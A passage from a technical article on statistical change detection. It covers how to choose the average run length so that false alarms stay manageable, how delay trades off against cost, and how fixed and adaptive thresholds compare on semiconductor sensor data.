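The choice between a fixed reference and one that updates automatically therefore depends on how much labeling people can do and whether faults are sudden or gradual. If a person can check a few hundred entries after each suspected shift, the monitor can keep a fixed reference and change it only with approval, as OWAD does. This also prevents the monitor from learning a slow fault as normal without anyone noticing. If nobody can check, the monitor has to update automatically, and it will detect sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

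### An alarm budget

People can check the alarms only if there are few enough of them. Suppose each stream changes once a year, close to the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, and the ARL is 30 days. The detector then raises about 12 false alarms per stream each year. Even if it detects every real change, only about one alarm in 13 (8%) is real.

The table shows the effect of a longer ARL for a meter that takes one independent reading a minute. The delays are again leading terms, $\log\gamma$ divided by the KL divergence, for jumps in the mean of 1.2 standard deviations (large) and 0.1 standard deviations (small).

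| ARL | False alarms per year | Real alarms, at most | Delay for a jump of 1.2 | Delay for a jump of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 8% | 15 minutes | 36 hours |
| 1 year | 1 | 50% | 18 minutes | 44 hours |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 91% | 21 minutes | 52 hours |

Raising the ARL from 30 days to a year cuts false alarms from about 12 a year to 1 and lengthens the detection delay by less than a quarter. For a fault that costs little per hour, the longer ARL is clearly the better choice. The tradeoff is worse when readings are infrequent. With one reading a day, an ARL of 30 days is only 30 readings, and after raising it to a year, a jump of 1.2 takes about 8 days to detect instead of about 5.

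Dependence between readings affects the detection delay more than the ARL does. If readings follow an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.9, each provides only 1/19 as much evidence of a lasting shift in the mean as an independent reading would. With an ARL of 30 days, the delay in detecting the small jump then grows from 36 hours to about 28 days, nearly as long as the average time between false alarms.

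An ARL in readings can be misleading because, unlike one in days, it doesn't show how much time will pass between false alarms. Ackerman and colleagues point out that studies of detectors sometimes treat one false alarm in 100 readings as acceptable, and suggest that 5,000 may be a more suitable minimum. At one reading a minute, an ARL of 100 readings means about 14 false alarms a day, and one of 5,000 still means about two a week. False alarms also add up across streams, so with an ARL of 30 days on each of 189 services, a team would receive about six a day. To receive no more than one a day, it would need an ARL of 189 days on each service, at which about a third of the alarms could be real.

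The best ARL also depends on what a late alarm costs. Let $N$ be the average number of readings between real changes, $f$ the cost of a false alarm, $d$ the cost of each reading of delay, and $D$ the KL divergence. The cost per real change is then about

$$\frac{N f}{\gamma} + \frac{d \log\gamma}{D},$$

which is lowest at $\gamma = N f D / d$. If a late alarm becomes ten times as expensive, the best ARL is ten times shorter.

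Suppose the small jump happens once a year, independent readings arrive once a minute, and each false alarm costs $50, which might pay for half an hour of an analyst's time. If an undetected change costs $100 an hour, the best ARL is about 55 days. If it costs $1,000 an hour, the best ARL is five and a half days, which means 67 false alarms a year for one real change. More than 98% of the alarms would then be false, even with a well-tuned detector. This holds only as long as people keep responding to alarms, because the formula treats the delay as fixed and alarm fatigue increases it.

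Counts from a semiconductor factory show the same trade-off. *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (Li and Gautam, 2025) compares fixed and adaptive thresholds on sensor records with 143 labelled defects and 1,620 normal cases. The fixed threshold is the 99th percentile of the training scores. The adaptive thresholds follow the recent average and spread of the scores, over several window lengths or within separate segments of the series.

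| Threshold | Defects found | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra defect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Several windows, strict | 30 | 81 | 2.9 |
| Several windows, loose | 40 | 149 | 6.8 |
| Separate segments, loose | 43 | 183 | 11.3 |

The last column gives the number of extra false alarms for each extra defect found. If a missed defect costs as much as five unnecessary inspections, the strict adaptive threshold is the best of the four. If it costs as much as 20, the last threshold in the table is best, although four out of five of its alarms are false. Every setting misses at least 100 of the 143 defects, so a better anomaly score would help more than any choice of threshold. Li and Gautam report that the adaptive thresholds roughly triple the F1 score, but they compare them with a single fixed threshold that raises far fewer alarms. A lower fixed threshold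 might have found as many defects with the same number of false alarms.
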